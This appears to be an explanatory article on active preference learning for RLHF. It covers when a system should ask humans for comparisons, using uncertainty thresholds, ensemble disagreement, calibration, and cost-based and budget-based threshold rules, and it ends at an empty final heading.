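# When to ask a human in preference learning: uncertainty thresholds and ensemble disagreement

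## Learning from comparisons and choosing what to ask

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what people want from their choices between alternatives. A person looks at two outputs, such as two chatbot answers or two short clips of a simulated robot, and says which is better. Each such request is called a preference query. Developers use the answers to train a preference predictor, a model that estimates the probability that a person will prefer the first item of a pair. They then use the predictor in place of human judgement in the far larger number of cases that people don't have time to review. The most familiar application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to turn raw language models into assistants, but the idea is older. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues,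 2023) traces it to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011.

A computer can generate almost unlimited pairs to compare, but a person has to read or watch each pair before answering. A system that learns from comparisons therefore needs a way to choose which pairs to show a person. One approach trains a single predictor and asks a person whenever its uncertainty passes a threshold. Another trains several predictors and asks where they disagree. Both usually start from the same model of how people choose.

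### From choices to scores

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have a single correct form. Liu, Shi and Sun take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to different chatbots. Someone asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is good to check. The person preferred the second answer. The resulting label records only which answer won, so it doesn't show whether the person cared about the name or liked the caution, or how strongly.

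To generalise from such records, most systems use a reward model, which gives each item a score and which training adjusts so that preferred items score higher. For language models, the usual construction takes a pretrained model, removes the final layer that produces words and puts in its place a layer that produces one number. For robot behaviour, the score of a clip is the sum of the scores of its steps. The link between scores and choices is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

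P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, their difference is the reward gap, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the reward gap is 1 and the predicted preference for A is 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a single score means nothing by itself, and scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%.

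Training minimises the logistic loss, which for one labelled pair is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, and the correction to the scores is about 2.7 times as strong when they pick B. Over many labels, these corrections push the scores towards values that make the observed choices as probable as possible.

Some newer methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) calculates the score from the language model being trained. It divides the answer's probability under the current model by its probability under the model before this training, then multiplies the logarithm of that ratio by a constant. The loss keeps the same form, so a DPO-trained model also has a reward gap for every pair, which a selection method can use.

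The Bradley-Terry model makes the strong assumption that one set of scores describes everybody. Liu and colleagues note that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. A common fix is to multiply the reward gap between two items by a reliability factor for each annotator. With a gap of 1, an annotator with a factor of 2 prefers the higher-scoring item 88% of the time, and one with a factor of one half prefers it 62% of the time. Inconsistent answers can also be informative. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that a noisy annotator's error rate carries information about how far apart two items are, whereas a perfectly reliable annotator reveals only their order.

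### Why the choice of pairs matters

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, a 2026 paper on query selection, begins with the problem that human labels are expensive and slow to collect. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) cite zephyr-7b-beta, a fairly small open language model whose fine-tuning relied on about 62,000 labelled comparisons. The problem is worse where only a specialist can judge, and Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) write in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that the high cost of preference data limits RLHF especially in expert domains and in domains with few resources.

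Some comparisons also provide more information than others. For a reward model that scores items as a weighted sum of their features, Liu and colleagues give a formula for how much information one comparison adds about the weights. The formula has two factors. The first is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference. It is 0.25 at 50%, about 0.20 at 73% and less than 0.05 at 95%, so a comparison with a nearly certain outcome adds little. The second factor grows with the difference between the two items' features. A label on two identical answers therefore adds no information, even though their predicted preference is exactly 50%.

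In active learning, the learner chooses which examples people label. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) introduced an idea that still shapes the field. It proposed training a committee of models on the same examples, then asking about an input that half the committee classifies one way and half the other. Each model is a hypothesis that fits every answer so far, so an even split means that the next answer will eliminate about half of the remaining hypotheses. The information gain, meaning the expected reduction in uncertainty about the model's parameters, is then close to one bit, the most that a yes-or-no answer can give.

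Their simplest illustration is a game in which a player looks for a hidden number between 0 and 1 and learns after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. Random guesses soon almost always fall outside the interval that could still contain the number, and those guesses add no information. Guessing the midpoint halves the interval each time, so ten guesses shrink it to less than a thousandth of its original length. A large committee approximates the midpoint without calculating it, which is useful because the calculation is impossible in realistic models.

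Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, doubted that this would carry over to practice, since the theory assumed that the data were noise-free and that a perfect classifier existed. Preference data violate the first assumption. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even correct scores may predict only a 73% preference for one item, so a person who chooses the other has not shown that the scores are wrong. Lewis and Gale's alternative, uncertainty sampling, needs just one classifier. The classifier is applied to all unlabelled examples, a person labels those with a predicted probability closest to 50%, and the classifier is retrained before the process repeats. They conceded that a single classifier tends to underestimate the true uncertainty.

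Their experiment involved sorting news headlines into ten categories. Starting from three examples of a category, the method chose 996 more, four at a time, from a collection of 319,463. In most categories the resulting classifier matched or beat what random selection achieved with 100,000 labels or more, and in some cases it needed 500 times fewer labels. Much of this reduction came from the task, because no category covered more than half a percent of the headlines, so a random thousand contained at most a handful of useful examples. Preference pairs have no such rare class, because either item can win and a random sample will contain plenty of both outcomes. There is little reason to expect as large a reduction for them.

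Recent gains are smaller, though still large. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Their system selects queries with a model of reward uncertainty, but it also updates the models as answers arrive and changes the reinforcement signal, so the tenfold saving can't be attributed to query selection alone. The baseline for any selection method is random selection, which Kaufmann and colleagues report has performed competitively in some studies. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) examines the difficulty of beating it for modern language models.

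### Two kinds of uncertainty

A predicted preference of 50% can arise in two ways. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even with unlimited data because people answer the pair inconsistently. For example, if two thank-you notes are equally polite, but one is a little warmer and the other a little shorter, some readers will choose the first and some the second, and the same reader may choose differently next week. A predictor that gives 50% here is correct, and a thousand more labels wouldn't change its prediction.

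Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, so more labels would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. In a preference query, a human would choose between the translations "head" and "tail". A predictor trained without any Swahili may give each translation a 50% probability, as it would for the sides of a coin, but every Swahili speaker would pick "head", and a few labels on such pairs would resolve the uncertainty.

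How much of the uncertainty is aleatoric depends on who answers. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) used language models in place of human judges and asked two models to judge the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 repeated its choice more than 90% of the time, but the older GPT-3.5 did so only about 60% of the time. Coin tosses would agree half the time, so GPT-3.5's choices on those pairs were mostly noise. The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can also shift. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that an extra feature can separate two classes that previously overlapped. For preferences, the reader's identity could be such a feature. A split between people who like brevity and people who like warmth looks random only while the predictor has no information about who is reading.

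### The score and the rule

Query selection involves two separate design choices, which descriptions often conflate. The first is the score, which measures how worthwhile it is to ask a human about a pair. It may be one predictor's uncertainty or ensemble disagreement, which is the spread among the probabilities that several separately trained predictors give. The second is the rule for deciding which pairs to ask about based on their scores. With either score, a system may ask whenever the score passes a threshold, or it may rank a batch of pairs and ask about the top few.

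| | Ask whenever the score passes a threshold | Rank a batch and ask about the top few |
|---|---|---|
| One predictor's uncertainty | ADPO, by Ji and colleagues: ask when the reward gap is small | Uncertainty sampling, by Lewis and Gale: ask about the examples closest to 50% |
| An ensemble's disagreement | Query by committee, by Seung and colleagues: screen inputs until the committee splits | Ensemble variance, as in the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues: ask where the predictions spread most |

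Query by committee uses an ensemble, but Seung and colleagues ran it as a filter on a stream of random inputs, selecting those that provoked disagreement. With two members, the threshold is whether they differ. Lewis and Gale ranked their examples and mentioned a threshold only as a possible way to reduce computation in later work, since a system could then take the first examples that qualify instead of scoring the whole collection.

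A system that always asks about the ten highest-ranked pairs in each batch will ask ten questions even when every pair has a predicted preference above 95%. A threshold instead fixes the standard a pair must meet and lets the number of questions vary. ADPO's main experiment used a reward gap of 1.5, equivalent to a predicted preference of 82%. At that threshold, the system asks nothing about a batch in which every pair lies above 82%, and it asks about every pair in a batch of close calls. A threshold can also handle pairs one at a time as they arrive, while ranking needs a pool to choose from. However, the total labeling cost under a threshold is unknown in advance. Query by committee had a similar problem, as Seung and colleagues found that the wait for the next disagreement grows without limit as the committee improves.

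ADPO and Christiano and colleagues' method differ in both the score and the rule, so comparing them could not show which difference was responsible for the result.

### Two reasons for asking

A system may ask a person to compare a pair in order to get that particular answer right or to improve the predictor for later, and the two aims can favour different pairs. Suppose a tool has drafted two replies to a customer and must send one. If the predicted preference is 52%, asking the person in charge settles which reply to send, and it hardly matters whether the 52% reflects divided tastes or a lack of data. The source of the uncertainty matters a great deal when the aim is to improve the predictor. A label on the two thank-you notes would shift the scores in a more or less arbitrary direction, whereas a label on "kichwa" would fill a real gap. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the general point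 that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to a system that has to decide at once, but not to one that can postpone the decision or act to reduce its uncertainty.

Lewis and Gale faced a version of this conflict in text search, where the user wants relevant texts now but the system learns most from texts it is unsure about. They compared the two choices on a category of headlines about Burma, using 999 labels for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system's accuracy score was 0.20 when it asked about the headlines most likely to belong to the category and 0.65 when it asked about those it was unsure of.

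A threshold suits the first aim, because whether the predictor's answer is good enough to use is a question about a single pair. Ranking suits the second, where a developer has a label budget (a fixed number of human answers) and wants the model to learn as much as possible from them. ADPO combines the two aims. When it does not ask a human, it trains on a pseudo-label, which is the predictor's own answer, so a wrong answer harms training immediately. The human answers it requests also serve as training data.

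Whether to ask about uncertain or confident predictions can depend on the aim. Muldrew and colleagues first select prompts on which the language model's output is most varied, then prefer the resulting pairs with a large reward gap, which ADPO would leave to the predictor. Asking about these pairs would make no sense if the aim were only to label them correctly, because the predictor is probably right already. Muldrew and colleagues argue that asking helps the predictor learn, because early in training it is often confidently wrong, and an answer that contradicts a confident prediction produces the largest correction. Whether such errors are common enough to justify all the questions that merely confirm the prediction depends on how well the predictor's confidence matches its accuracy.

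## How a single predictor measures its own uncertainty

A single predictor provides two kinds of evidence about its uncertainty. The first is the prediction itself, since a preference of 52% is less certain than one of 95%. The second is how far a new pair lies from the pairs that people have already labelled. Using the prediction takes no extra calculation, but measuring the distance does, and it sometimes requires a change to the model.

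### Scores read off the prediction

Three scores use nothing but the prediction. With p for the predicted preference for item A and g for the reward gap r(A) − r(B), they are:

- the distance of the probability from one half, |p − 0.5|
- the entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which measures in bits how unpredictable the answer is
- the absolute reward gap, |g|

A pair is uncertain when the predicted probability p is close to one half, the gap g is small or the entropy is high. For one Bradley-Terry predictor, all three measures put pairs in the same order of uncertainty. Because p = σ(g), the distance of p from one half is ½ tanh(|g|/2), which increases with |g|. Entropy is the same for p and 1 − p and falls as p moves away from one half, so a smaller distance always means higher entropy.

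| Absolute reward gap | Probability for the favoured item | Distance from one half | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.45 | 0.28 |

A developer who picks the 50 most uncertain pairs out of 1,000 therefore gets the same 50 from each score. Likewise, ADPO's gap threshold of 1.5 is equivalent to an entropy threshold of 0.69 bits. The scores are no longer equivalent if the probability depends on anything besides the gap. For example, if annotators have reliability factors, a gap of 1 gives a probability of 88% for an annotator with a factor of 2, while a gap of 1.5 gives 68% for an annotator with a factor of 0.5, so the pair with the larger gap is less certain.

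These scores are useful for finding mistakes. In *CAMEL* (2026), a paper on reward modelling, the language model Qwen3-14B predicted the preferences in a public dataset. Its wrong predictions clustered at low confidence, and its accuracy rose substantially with confidence. A person who labels the least certain pairs will therefore see more of the predictor's mistakes than if they labelled the same number of random pairs.

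Their main weakness is that they mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The pair of thank-you notes and the pair of translations of "kichwa" both get 50%, so they get the same score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods in reward models, gives the standard way to split the entropy. One part is the average entropy across all plausible settings of the model's parameters, which is aleatoric. The other is the information the answer would provide about which setting is right, which is epistemic. A single predictor has only one setting of its parameters, so it can give the total entropy but can't split it.

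A small gap also doesn't reliably indicate that people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that ordinary reward models, which output one number per answer, predict similar rewards whether annotators agree about a pair or are divided. A pair that divides annotators evenly can therefore have a large gap, and a threshold on the gap won't select it for human review.

### The width of a pair in a linear model

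Distance is easiest to calculate in a linear reward model. Suppose that a pretrained language model turns each item into a list of features z, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·z. A pair then affects the prediction only through its difference vector d = z(A) − z(B), and the reward gap is θ·d. A matrix summarises which differences people have already judged:

H = λI + Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ

The sum runs over the labelled pairs, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant that keeps H invertible before there are any labels. The width of a new pair is

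w(d) = √(dᵀH⁻¹d)

It is large when d points in a direction that few labelled pairs cover.

For example, a predictor might use two features, warmth and formality, with λ set to 1. People have compared 99 pairs of notes, and in each pair one note was one unit warmer and both were equally formal. Every difference vector is (1, 0), so H is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and H⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 0.01 and 1. A new pair that differs only by one unit of warmth has a width of √0.01 = 0.1, while a pair that differs only by one unit of formality has a width of √1 = 1. One label on the formality pair would reduce its width to 0.71, but one more label on the warmth pair would reduce its width only from 0.1 to 0.0995.

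This calculation doesn't use the 99 answers. The width for warmth is 0.1 whether people chose the warmer note 99 times or 50 times, because there is plenty of data either way. This is why the width measures epistemic uncertainty and the reward gap doesn't. The width is also zero for two identical items, whereas a gap-based score would make them the first pair to ask a human about.

The width alone doesn't show whether the answer is in doubt. A pair with a gap of 5 and a width of 1 is unfamiliar, but its outcome is fairly predictable. A common remedy combines the gap and the width into an interval, g ± βw, where β sets how cautious the system is. With a gap of 0.5 and β = 2, a width of 0.1 gives predicted preferences between 57% and 67%, while a width of 1 gives a range of 18% to 92%. Ji and colleagues' theoretical algorithm, APPO, applies its threshold to the width alone.

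The exact Bayesian version of H multiplies each labelled pair's contribution by p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. The 99 labels then count as no more than about 25, and the width for warmth rises to about 0.2. *RewardUQ* omits these weights because they depend on the current scores, so including them would mean recalculating the whole sum after every update. Without them, each new label only adds one term to the matrix.

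The width can only be as good as the language model's features. If they don't record whether an answer contains a factual error, for example, such an error can't make a pair look unfamiliar. *RewardUQ* found that methods that keep the language model fixed, including this one, performed much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model.

*ACTIVEDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to nonlinear models. It replaces an item's features with the gradient of its reward, meaning the list of how much the reward would change if each parameter changed slightly. In a linear model the gradient is the feature vector, so the method reduces to the width above. For very wide, fully connected networks, the paper proves that the error in a predicted reward gap is, with high probability, at most a multiple of this width plus a small constant. The argument that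 this carries over to language models is less formal.

Gradients for a language model have billions of entries, so Lin and colleagues take them only for a small set of added weights (LoRA), about 1–2% of the full model. They then compress the gradients by random projection to 8,192 numbers; larger projections brought no gain. They also scale every gradient to the same length, because gradient size varies with the length of the answer and would otherwise affect which pairs the method selects. In each round, the method picks 50 pairs from 3,000. It adds each pair to the matrix as soon as it is chosen, so that the next choice differs from it. It can do this before anyone has answered because the matrix doesn't depend on the answers.

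### Why the variance of a single score is ill-defined

The width above is defined for a pair of items. For a reward model trained on comparisons, the uncertainty of a single item's score is ill-defined, so it is not a sound basis for choosing which items to ask about. Only differences between scores matter, so the labels cannot determine a constant added to the scores of all answers to one prompt. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that even infinite data would not determine this constant.

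Suppose two training runs fit the labels equally well, but one scores a pair of answers 3 and 2 while the other scores them 103 and 102. The reward gap is 1 in both runs, so its standard deviation is zero, and both runs predict a 73% chance that the first answer is preferred. The standard deviation of the first answer's score is about 71, which could be mistaken for high uncertainty about the preference.

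A single linear model has the same problem. If a feature of the prompt, such as whether it mentions a funeral, replaces formality in the example, that feature cancels in every difference vector because both answers share the prompt. H then keeps its initial value of 1 in that direction however many labels people provide. The width of a single answer with features (1, 1) therefore never falls below 1, even after the width of a pair that differs only in warmth has fallen to 0.1.

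Adding the same constant to both rewards in a pair doesn't change the gap between them, so one way to keep that constant out of the uncertainty estimate is to calculate uncertainty only for gaps. *RewardUQ* trains its ensembles with a penalty that pulls the two scores of each pair towards a sum of zero, which removes most of the freedom to shift them. Xu and colleagues use a pairwise predictor, which reads the prompt and both answers together and outputs the gap directly, so there are no separate scores to shift.

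A pairwise predictor takes more computation than an ordinary reward model when there are many answers to compare. Four answers need only four scores from an ordinary reward model, but they form twelve ordered pairs. The pairwise predictor may give a different gap when two answers swap places, so Xu and colleagues train on both orders and average the two results.

### A distance-aware output layer

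An ordinary neural network has no built-in measure of distance from its training data. Liu, Padhy and colleagues explain in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) that the network's confidence depends on how far an input lies from the decision boundary, where the probability is 50%. An input unlike anything in the training data can lie far from that boundary, and the network then gives it a probability near 0 or 100%. Their remedy, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), first appeared in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). It changes both the hidden layers and the output layer.

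Spectral normalisation, the change to the hidden layers, limits how much a layer's weights can stretch distances. Without it, training may give quite different inputs nearly the same internal representation, making an unfamiliar input indistinguishable from familiar ones. In transformers and similar networks, each layer adds a correction to its input. If the corrections for two inputs differ by at most a fraction α of the distance between them, the layer multiplies that distance by something between 1 − α and 1 + α. After ten such layers with α = 0.1, distances are between 0.35 and 2.6 times their original size. Real networks preserve distances only approximately, because they compress their inputs and lose some distances in doing so. Too strict a limit would also prevent them from learning much.

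The new output layer resembles the linear model. It passes the internal representation of the pair through a fixed set of random cosine functions to get features φ, and the reward gap g is a weighted sum of those features. After training, one more pass through the labelled pairs builds a matrix of the same kind as H:

S = τI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

Here τ plays the part of λ. For a new pair, the variance v, the variance factor u and the predicted preference are

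v = φᵀS⁻¹φ

u = √(1 + κv)

p = σ(g / u)

The constant κ is usually π/8, or about 0.39. The cosine features of two pairs overlap less as their representations move apart, so a pair far from all the labelled data has a variance close to the maximum, and its prediction moves towards 50%. With a gap of 2, a variance of 0 gives u = 1 and a preference of 88%, while a variance of 8 gives u ≈ 2 and a preference of 73%. Dividing by u can make SNGP's prediction less confident but cannot change which item it favours, because the gap keeps the same sign.

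A threshold on the final p would mix the two kinds of uncertainty again. Xu and colleagues added SNGP to a pairwise predictor built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They treat g as the aleatoric part and put the threshold on u to decide which pairs a slower AI judge should assess. On two benchmarks, accuracy fell as u rose, and u was higher on the benchmarks than on data similar to the training data. The new layer had little effect on accuracy, which was 87.3% with it and 87.7% without it on one benchmark, and 68.0% and 68.7% on the other.

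The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) ranks SNGP among the strongest methods that need only one model, but notes that SNGP misses one source of uncertainty. Training from a different starting point could have produced a network with different internal features that fits the same labels, and the output layer of a single network doesn't capture the uncertainty about which of these networks is right.

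### Calibration

A threshold of 82% means what it should only if people choose the predicted item in about 82% of the pairs given that prediction. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines a pairwise predictor as calibrated if, among all comparisons with a predicted preference of p, people choose the first item in a fraction p. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate step to convert reward scores into calibrated probabilities wherever a system uses confidence to decide who or what handles a case.

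The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins, often ten, and averages the difference between prediction and outcome, giving each bin weight in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |observed frequency in bin b − average prediction in bin b|

Suppose the predictions average 90% in one bin of 100 pairs, of which 80 come out as predicted, and 60% in another bin of 100, of which 58 do. Each bin holds half the pairs, so the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06. Many preference datasets list the preferred item first, which would make the observed frequency 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* avoids this by counting each pair in both orders.

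A low calibration error does not by itself make a predictor useful for choosing queries. If each pair is counted in both orders, a predictor that always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every pair the same uncertainty and so cannot rank them. Liu, Padhy and colleagues make the same point about classifiers in general. They prefer measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, which is minimised only by predicting the true probabilities. Errors within a bin can also cancel. If half the pairs predicted at 80% come out as predicted every time and the other half only 60% of the time, the average is still 80% and the bin shows no calibration error.

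Reward models are fairly well calibrated where this has been measured. *RewardUQ* reports calibration errors below 0.1 for models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, although the smaller model's predictions clustered near 50%. A fixed threshold, such as a gap of 1.5, would therefore send many more pairs to people with a small predictor. Thies and colleagues found that the more accurate reward models on a public leaderboard tended to be better calibrated. The link was weakest in mathematics and in following precise instructions, perhaps because one small slip can make an otherwise good answer wrong.

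Temperature scaling, the simplest fix for poor calibration, divides every reward gap by one number, the temperature, which a developer fits on labelled pairs kept out of training. A temperature of 2 turns a gap of 3 into 1.5 and a prediction of 95% into 82%. *Safety-Flag* (2026) applied it to general-purpose language models that moderate content, all of them overconfident, with fitted temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. Calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but the order of the items did not change. Temperature scaling therefore changes which preference pairs a system asks about if it uses a fixed threshold, but not if it always asks about the 50 most uncertain pairs in a batch.

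A fitted temperature may not transfer to new data. *BALAR* (2026) reports fitted temperatures above 1 on one dataset, where the models were overconfident, and below 1 on another, where they were underconfident. In RLHF, the data change during training because the language model that writes the answers is changing, so a temperature fitted in the first week may be wrong by the fourth.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) questions the usual practice of fitting to a single correct label per item when people disagree. Preference datasets that keep only the majority vote have this problem, since they record a six-to-four split the same way as a unanimous choice. A predictor that matched such labels perfectly would give the majority choice close to 100% when it should give 60%.

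### Confident errors

A confident error is a high predicted preference for the item that people reject. If the longer answer was also the better one in most labelled pairs, the predictor may learn to reward length. It could then give a 95% probability that people will prefer a long answer with a false claim to a short, correct one. Probability, entropy and reward gap all place this pair near the bottom of the list of pairs to send to people. Rescaling doesn't help. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) notes the same limit for language models that judge cause and effect, where temperature scaling cannot correct cases in which the wrong label scores higher. A threshold high enough to include this pair would also include every pair with a prediction below 95%, so people would have to label nearly everything.

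Some of these errors are systematic. Xu and colleagues cite a leading reward model that scored 46.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model judges content rather than style.

Distance scores can detect a confident error if the pair is unlike the labelled data, because the width and u are then large whatever the prediction. They miss the error in the length example because pairs of a long and a short answer are common in the labelled data, so the width is small and u is close to 1.

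Confident errors do the most harm when the system trains on its own predictions. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on mathematics problems, using the majority answer among each model's own attempts as a pseudo-label. Performance improved at first and then collapsed, while the pseudo-labels became steadily less accurate. Removing the wrong pseudo-labels kept training stable, which suggests that they caused the collapse. Adding correct labels for some problems, selected based on the distribution of the model's answers, did not prevent it. Unlike mathematics problems, preference pairs often have no single right answer, but ADPO also trains on predictions that no person has checked.

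The alternative is to ask about confident predictions on purpose, as Muldrew and colleagues do. When Lin and colleagues tested that method on a Llama-2 model, with a reward model in place of human judges, it did well in the first round on both datasets but later did worse than random selection. They attribute this to confident errors becoming rarer as the predictor improves, so that later answers mostly confirm its predictions. From then on, a more efficient check is to have people label a small random sample of the pairs that the system would otherwise leave to the predictor. If the predictor's average confidence on 100 sampled pairs is 95%, people should contradict about 5 of its predictions. If they contradict 15, the threshold is letting through too many errors.

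## How to set the threshold

The number of errors a threshold should let through depends on how much harm an error does and how much a label costs. A developer who can estimate both can calculate the threshold directly. Often the developer instead has a fixed label budget or a maximum error rate, and each requires a different method.

### Weighing errors against labels

Let L be the cost of a wrong answer, c the cost of a human label, e the rate at which people give the wrong answer, and p a calibrated probability from the preference predictor. The predictor's answer is the item with the higher probability, so it is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). Using that answer has an expected cost of L × min(p, 1 − p). Asking a person costs c for the label, plus L × e for the chance that the person is wrong. The system should therefore ask when

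L × min(p, 1 − p) > c + L × e

Dividing by L shows that the system should ask when the predictor's chance of error exceeds c/L + e. For illustration, suppose an error costs $5 (L) and a label costs $1 (c). If people never make mistakes (e = 0), the system should ask when the predictor's chance of error is above 20%, or its confidence is below 80% (a reward gap of 1.39). If people are wrong 10% of the time, the error limit rises to 30%, and the system should ask only when its confidence is below 70% (a reward gap of 0.85). If people are wrong 30% of the time, the limit reaches 50% and the system should never ask.

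Given a threshold, the rule also gives the cost ratio that would justify it. At ADPO's threshold, a gap of 1.5, the chance of error is 18%, so if annotators make no mistakes, the threshold makes sense when an error costs about 5.5 times as much as a label.

This is a version of a rule from pattern recognition for classifiers that may reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow (1970) described the optimal rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. In the cost-based form given in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the classifier should reject an input when the expected cost of classifying it exceeds a fixed rejection cost. In a preference query, a person judges the rejected pair, so the rejection cost is c + L × e. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case with a rejection cost of 0.2 and an error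 cost of 1, which gives the same 80% threshold as the dollar example. It also points out that probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. The predictor's calibration therefore matters mainly near the threshold.

Poor calibration near the threshold can be expensive. If the predictor reports 85% confidence on pairs it gets right only 70% of the time, the rule accepts its answers at an expected cost of $1.50 each, when a label would have cost $1. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using Chow's rule when confidence scores are inexact estimates from data, as a reward model's scores always are.

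The human error rate, e, depends on whose preference counts. Suppose 60% of users prefer the first of two answers and the aim is to please the next user. The predictor chooses the first answer and is wrong 40% of the time. A randomly chosen annotator will disagree with the next user 48% of the time, so replacing the prediction with the annotator's label would make the result worse, even if the label were free. Asking the next user directly would reduce e to zero.

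Chow's rule also leaves out the value of the label for later predictions. If that value is V, the system should ask when

L × min(p, 1 − p) + V > c + L × e

If an error costs $5, a label costs $1, annotators make no mistakes and V is $0.50, the system should ask when its confidence is below 90% instead of 80%. V is close to zero for the two thank-you notes, but it could be large for "kichwa" if many later pairs involve Swahili. V also changes during training, since an early label can improve thousands of later predictions and the last one improves none. V is hard to calculate in dollars, which is one reason developers often start from a budget instead.

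### Spending a fixed budget

A developer who can afford 500 labels and expects 10,000 pairs can send 5% of them to a human. To do this as pairs arrive, the system stores the absolute reward gaps of, say, the last 1,000 pairs and sets the threshold at their 5% quantile, the 50th smallest gap. If that gap is 0.2, the system sends the next pair to a human only if its gap is below 0.2. It then adds the new gap to the list, drops the oldest and recalculates the threshold.

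The number of questions will still differ from the plan, so the system should regularly recalculate the target percentage. If it has used 260 labels after 4,000 pairs, it has 240 left for the remaining 6,000, and the target falls to 4%. *Active learning for data streams* (Cacciarelli and Kulahci, 2023) covers a method of this kind, the balanced incremental quantile filter.

The threshold a budget produces can show whether that budget is reasonable. At a gap of 0.2, the predictor has a 45% chance of error. If each error costs $5 and annotators are always right, the system is leaving pairs to the predictor at an expected cost of up to $2.25 each. A label costs $1, so a larger budget would save money. If the threshold is a gap of 3, the least certain pairs above it cost only about $0.24 each in expected errors, and many of the labels below it cost more than the errors they prevent. Unless those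 labels are valuable for training, the developer should leave part of the budget unspent.

### How the query rate drifts

With a fixed threshold, the system asks fewer questions as the predictor's scores spread further apart, which usually happens during training. Suppose the system asks about every pair with an absolute reward gap below 1.5, and the gaps follow a normal distribution centred on zero. It would ask about 87% of pairs when the standard deviation is 1, 55% when it is 2, and 29% when it is 4.

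Asking fewer questions as the predictor's scores spread is right if the predictor has become more accurate. However, scores can also spread when a predictor trains repeatedly on the same labels or on its own pseudo-labels. People are then asked fewer questions, and have fewer chances to correct the predictor, even though it is no more accurate.

Some methods make the threshold depend on the answers. Cacciarelli and Kulahci describe one from 2005, by Dasgupta and colleagues, that starts with a high threshold and halves it until the examples sent to people include enough wrong predictions. An approach by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues has no cut-off. Applied to a reward gap g, it asks with probability b / (b + |g|), where b controls the overall rate. With b = 0.5, the system always asks when the gap is zero, 25% of the time when it is 1.5 and 14% when it is 3. Because it still checks some confident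 predictions, it can discover confident errors.

Changes in the data can raise or lower the query rate. As a chatbot improves, its two answers to a prompt may become equally good, which shrinks the gaps and makes the system ask more often. In the normal distribution above, if the standard deviation fell from 2 to 1, the share of pairs sent to people would rise from 55% to 87%. But if the predictor gives large gaps to an unfamiliar kind of prompt, the system will ask less often even as its errors increase.

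A quantile threshold keeps the rate steady through both changes once its list of recent gaps reflects them. But a steady rate isn't ideal after a shift, because the predictor then needs more labels. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) proposes raising the budget when a detector finds a shift and lowering it afterwards to compensate. For example, a system that normally asks about 5% of pairs could ask about 10% of the next 1,000 and 2.5% of the 2,000 after that. It would use 150 labels, the same as at the normal rate.

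Slow answers can also waste labels. If people take a day to respond, dozens of nearly identical pairs may pass the threshold before the first answer arrives. Distance scores can avoid most of this duplication, since updating them doesn't require the answers.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

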